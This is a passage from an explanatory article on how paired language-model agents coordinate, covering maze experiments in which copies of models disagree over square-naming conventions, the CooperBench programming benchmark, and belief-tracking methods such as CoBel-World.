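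Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model first solved mazes alone, either with a complete map or with both half-maps, and then worked with a copy of itself. Nearly all scored lower in pairs, even though the pair had the same information between them as the single agent with both half-maps. Smaller models that developers had trained to imitate larger ones lost especially much. The scores of some identical pairs show how much the models differed:

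| Model | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 |
| o3 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 came into conflict because they named the squares differently. The first agent gave each square's row and then its column, while the second gave the column first. Neither noticed, because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same either way. When the first agent suggested moving to (1,2), which had no wall, the second replied that its map showed a wall at (1,2), meaning the square that the first agent would have called (2,1).

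The first agent accepted that the way was blocked and gave up a true belief. It then agreed to move down to (2,1), where its partner had seen a wall. It had also mistakenly listed that square as clear, though its map showed it as hidden. The agents needed to agree on how to name the squares. A rule for weighing one map against the other would not have helped, because the two maps did not disagree.

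Other conflicts did come from mistakes about the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash told Grok-3-mini that (2,2) was a wall. Grok-3-mini replied that the map Gemini had described earlier showed it as clear, and asked it to confirm. Gemini checked, said it had misread its map, and the two continued. This worked because Gemini had already described its map, so Grok could check the later claim against that description instead of having to decide which model to trust.

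Strong and medium-strength models disagreed more often than weak ones, and strong models were more likely than medium-strength ones to argue about strategy or what their words meant. Copies of the same model disagreed less often than different models did. A lack of disagreement may just mean that neither agent has noticed a mistake.

### Who speaks first

The opening message had a large effect on the result. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In one example, o3 opened by listing every square it could see, explaining how it numbered the rows and columns, and asking about the squares it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini began by describing only the squares next to the start. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move, o3 also worked step by step and did not try to establish the whole map.

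A strong partner therefore did not make up for a weak one. Two weak models from different families could do worse together than each did with a copy of itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies, but 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which model started.

Based on these results, Davidson and colleagues proposed a remedy they call *relay inference*, in which a strong model begins the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given them the whole solution, but its message established how to refer to the squares. Bringing in o3 partway through a conversation between two weak models helped less, and the longer they had talked, the harder it was to recover.

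This is cheaper than using a strong model throughout. A designer might get a similar effect by fixing the coordinate system in advance, but cannot fix every convention for agents from different companies that meet on an unfamiliar task, the situation Davidson and colleagues had in mind. Mazes are also simpler than most real work, such as Davidson and colleagues' example of programmers who can each see only some of a project's files and have to agree on names, folders and software versions.

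### Separate work that has to fit together

*CooperBench*, published in January 2026, tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent writes a separate part of a change to the same software, and the parts have to work when combined. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both parts.

A calculation shows how much of this loss comes from working together. Suppose one agent completes both parts half the time, and the parts are equally hard and independent. It must then complete each part about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Two agents with the same ability, each doing one part, should also succeed half the time if combining their work caused no problems. A success rate of 25% would mean that half of the jobs they could have completed failed because the parts did not fit.

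Messages between the agents reduced *merge conflicts*, which are incompatible changes to the same lines of a program, but did not raise the success rate. Suppose one agent changes a function to take a price in cents instead of euros, while the other writes code in another file that still passes it euros. The changes merge without a conflict, but the program then charges one cent for every euro. The agents avoided each other's files, but they also needed to agree on what the function would do.

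Two of the causes of failure that *CooperBench* identifies are wrong expectations about the partner and broken commitments. They call for different remedies:

- **Wrong expectations.** The second agent assumes that the function still takes euros, although its partner has changed it or said that it would. Sending the new definition would help if the agent then used it, but an agent can receive a message and still carry on with its old picture of what its partner is doing.
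- **Broken commitments.** The first agent promises to leave the function alone and then changes it. Its partner was right to rely on the promise when it received it, so a clearer promise would not have prevented the failure. The agents need to keep to their announcements, as the leaders in the motorway example do, or report any change before their partner builds on the old plan.

Agents can check claims about software, which is an advantage over many other kinds of joint work. Before relying on a promise about a function, the second agent could read its current code or test it with a known price. A shared test would expose the mistake whether it came from a forgotten message, a wrong assumption or a broken promise, but only if someone thinks to test where the two parts meet.

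### Keeping track of what a partner believes

*CoBel-World* has agents keep an explicit record of beliefs, including what their partners are likely to believe, to prevent wrong expectations. Agents can use this record to decide whether a message is needed. For example, if a function no longer takes euros and an agent's record shows that its partner still expects it to, the agent has a reason to write. It can skip the message if the partner already knows about the change.

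Agents using this method communicated 64–79% less and completed their tasks 4–28% more efficiently. The drop in messages suggests that much of the usual conversation was unnecessary. The efficiency gain measures how well the agents completed their tasks, not how accurate their records were. An agent that wrongly recorded that its partner knew about a change would fail to send a message the partner needed.

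Methods that reduce talking and methods that encourage it conflict less than they seem to. An agent choosing a flat should mention the extra charge that only it has seen, but it should not repeat that A has the lower rent, which everyone knows. To do this, it needs some idea of what the others know. Consilience estimates this by checking which facts have come up and who has said little, while *CoBel-World* asks the agents to keep track of what the others know. An agent that cannot tell what its partner knows could ask, as the agent with the service manual did when it needed the error code.
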